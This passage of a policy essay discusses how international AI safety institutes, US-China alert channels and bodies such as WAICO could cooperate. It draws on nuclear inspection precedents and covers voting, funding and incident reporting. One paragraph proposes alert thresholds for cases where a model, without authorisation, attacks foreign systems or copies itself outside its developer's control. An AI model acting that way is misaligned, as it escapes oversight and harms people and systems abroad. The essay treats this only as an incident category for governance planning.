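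China's commerce ministry confirmed that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two presidents then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The governments did agree to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

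Treasury and trade officials have led these talks, and the evaluation institutes have had no visible part in them. That is a pity, because someone will have to decide which incidents deserve an alert, and evaluators are better placed than trade negotiators to advise on this.

### Governments in between

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They made three demands:

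- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

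The Call's original signatories included half of the Network's members: Australia, Canada, the European Union (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign. So the signatories can ask for access to the most capable models, but without the governments that have the most influence over the companies that make them. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed the Call and also belong to WAICO, so some governments evidently see no need to choose between the two camps.

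Britain wants to bring the great powers in through the G20. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China are both members of the G20, as are India, Brazil and Russia. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the text may be rather vague. Britain could at least offer the G20 the Network's definitions and test formats.

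Germany will probably be the easiest new member for the Network to add. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute. However, Wählisch (2026) reported in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that four cities were competing to host it and that the government had not settled its powers. The digital industry association Bitkom wants the institute to study only threats from frontier models, while researchers at a German AI centre want it to also cover privacy and the use of AI at work.

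France has a seat alongside the EU, so there is a precedent for admitting Germany too. Germany would bring money and skills, but its admission would make four of the 11 members European, which would not win over sceptical officials in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil. The Network could admit Germany together with a country such as India, which Wählisch lists among those that already have an institute.

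### How Argentina and Brazil came to inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants in secret, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since the early 1990s, inspectors from each country have checked the other's nuclear plants through a joint agency, ABACC. Two officials from each country sit on the commission that oversees the agency, so neither country can outvote the other.

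The two governments started with much smaller steps. In 1983 Argentina told Brazil about its enrichment plant shortly before announcing it to the world, and Brazil later did the same. Their presidents visited each other's plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the countries signed the agreement that created ABACC, and that December they signed another with the IAEA. They trusted each other's inspectors several years before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

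A sceptic would answer that Argentina and Brazil were already past the hardest part. Both had returned to civilian rule, neither had a bomb, and relations were improving. The United States and China are in an intense race, and *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions accusations of AI theft among the obstacles to cooperation. A visitor who learns how a laboratory trains its models could use the knowledge at home within months. So Chinese evaluators won't be working at Anthropic any time soon, and Americans won't be working at a Chinese developer. The two governments could still copy the first step that Argentina and Brazil took, which was to tell the other government about news before it became public.

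Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, offers a model for how a regional body could work with a global one. Its inspectors check civilian nuclear material throughout the EU, where the IAEA must also reach its own conclusions. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Europeans would be inspecting themselves. The compromise, in force since 1977, lets the IAEA use Euratom's work but also verify it independently. Since 1992 the two inspectorates have shared more instruments and divided up more tasks to avoid duplicating work.

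Both *Safer together* and Adan and colleagues suggest regional AI institutes for countries that can't afford their own. Southeast Asia would be an interesting place to try one. SESEC lists seven members of ASEAN, the regional association, as WAICO members, while Singapore belongs to the Network. A joint institute could pool staff and test models in the region's languages, and the Network could repeat a sample of its tests, as the IAEA does with Euratom's measurements. WAICO's members would then have colleagues who had seen the Network's methods first-hand.

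### What rivals could do first

The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026) argues for cooperation in specific fields, without waiting for agreement on broad principles. Lim and Kok describe experts who see room for such cooperation in cybersecurity and crisis management. For evaluators, the safest place to start is a common format for reporting tests, which American and Chinese institutes could both use without sharing secrets.

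They could then test models that anyone can download. Suppose each institute tests one American and one Chinese open-weight model on routine office tasks, with these results:

| | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| **American institute** | 64% | 52% |
| **Chinese institute** | 55% | 57% |

The American institute puts its country's model 12 points ahead, while the Chinese institute puts it 2 points behind. The home advantage is the difference between these two gaps:

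*(64 − 52) − (55 − 57) = 14 points*

This calculation doesn't depend on which institute is better at testing in general, because an institute that gets 5 more points out of both models doesn't change the gap between them. If each score comes from 400 separately drawn tasks, the standard error of the home advantage is about 4.9 points. Chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large, in either direction, about once in 220 times.

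A home advantage could arise without cheating, because American testers may know better how to prompt American models. To find out, the institutes could swap transcripts and prompts, and Singapore or another third party could repeat some of the tasks. The institutes should avoid hacking and biology at first, because both governments will want to keep their skill at drawing out those abilities to themselves.

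Agreeing on what counts as an incident would be more urgent. The definition used by all the institutes can be broad, but alerts between rival powers need a higher threshold, or officials will soon ignore them. The rival powers could start with cases in which a model, without authorisation, attacks a system in the other country or copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. Each alert would cover what happened, when, and whether it was still going on, but would not have to explain how the model did it.

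The convention that requires states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between rival powers. Governments negotiated it after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 and adopted it that September, and the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it despite the Cold War. But a government has little to gain by hiding a nuclear accident of this kind, because radiation crosses borders and other countries can measure it, as Sweden did after Chernobyl. An AI incident may leave no trace that foreigners can recognise, so governments would be more tempted to hide one, especially if it revealed what an unreleased model could do.

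Rival powers can't yet do some work together. Neither will give the other's testers its unreleased models, its classified test questions or details of an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards, and neither will accept the other's word that a model is harmless. An alert channel can't replace the trust this work requires.

### Votes, money and help for poorer members

Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* distinguishes how an organisation distributes votes from how large a majority it needs. The plans for the Network differ on both, and WAICO's agreement provides a third set of rules to compare with them.

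| | CSIS plan | Tiers | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Countries that can contribute | Countries with institutes as core members, others as associates or observers | Any state the Council approves |
| Decisions | More say for those who contribute more | Only core members vote | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote |
| Money | Members that lead should commit resources | Voluntary at first, perhaps a formula based on GDP later | Annual contributions by class, plus approved gifts |
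| Outsiders | Partnerships with bodies such as the OECD | Companies, universities and others join projects | Observer status for states and intergovernmental organisations |

Giving members votes in proportion to their contributions would reward effort, but the network would need a way to measure those contributions. CSIS put the British institute's annual budget at about $65 million in 2024 and most others at around $10 million. If each of the other nine members had spent $10 million and votes had followed budgets, Britain would have had 42 per cent of the votes and the United States about 6 per cent. American expertise justified a larger share, but members would disagree about how much larger.

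Equal votes can also let a minority of members decide. WAICO's plenary needs two-thirds of its members present, and if consensus fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would be enough to meet, and 18 of them, fewer than half the membership, could pass a decision. The Network now works by consensus or lets members opt in to projects, which suits voluntary tests. For shared guidance, requiring a large majority of all members would be safer than consensus, which has let a minority delay the IPCC's timetable for nearly three years. The Network could publish dissenters' reasons with the guidance.

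Under a GDP formula, the United States would pay nearly half of a joint budget, on recent figures. If it stopped paying, as it has at other international bodies, the secretariat might not survive. Capping each member's share at a quarter would limit the damage, but the other members would have to pay more from the start. WAICO has borrowed its contribution classes from the Universal Postal Union and may also accept money from companies if its Council approves. Because the Network tests developers' models, it should not take their money for its core work, even with similar approval.

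*Safer together* compares three ways to host a secretariat. Moving it from country to country shares influence but loses experience at each change. Keeping it in one country is efficient, but others may suspect bias. Placing it in an organisation such as the UN or the OECD could add legitimacy and steady funding but make decisions slower. Neither the UN nor the OECD would satisfy both the United States and China today, because China isn't a member of the OECD and the United States opposed even the membership of the UN's scientific panel. A small office in Singapore or Kenya might be easier for both to accept.

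Besides a seat, countries without frontier developers need trained testers, computing time and money for travel. The regular budget should pay for these, because the Codex trust fund relied on donations, which ran out. China has already announced training for developing countries, according to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*. If the Network offers these countries only documents, they may well find WAICO more useful.

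### Dangerous know-how and other people's rules

Opponents of wide membership fear that it would give hostile governments dangerous know-how. They are right that documents are only part of the problem, because experts also learn from conversations. A visitor who spends an hour discussing why one prompt worked and another failed could learn how to get more out of a model. Adan and colleagues list such techniques among the information institutes may want to withhold.

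But membership doesn't have to include access to everything. Iran belongs to the IAEA but isn't entitled to Brazil's centrifuge designs. The Network could restrict dangerous findings to cleared institutes and let all members work on the rest. Security standards alone would not settle whether to clear a Chinese institute, because it could meet them and still pass the findings to China's military, which would worry an American official more than carelessness. The Network would have to admit that it was excluding Chinese institutes from these findings for political reasons, and China would have the same reason to keep its own findings from the Americans.

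Opponents of a club object that ten governments would be writing rules for everyone else. The Network can answer that its guidance is voluntary. This is a good answer so far, but it will weaken if governments start to buy only models tested by the Network's methods. To sell to them, a Brazilian developer would have to follow rules that Brazil had no part in writing.

The Network could reduce this problem by inviting non-members, including WAICO, to comment on every draft, and publishing its replies. If its guidance became a condition for selling AI, the countries whose developers had to comply should also get a vote on it. American officials may object that this would let China weaken the tests. Requiring a large majority would make that difficult, and any government could still set stricter rules for its own purchases. Without such an arrangement, WAICO may write separate rules, and the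 Brazilian developer would have to test the same model twice.
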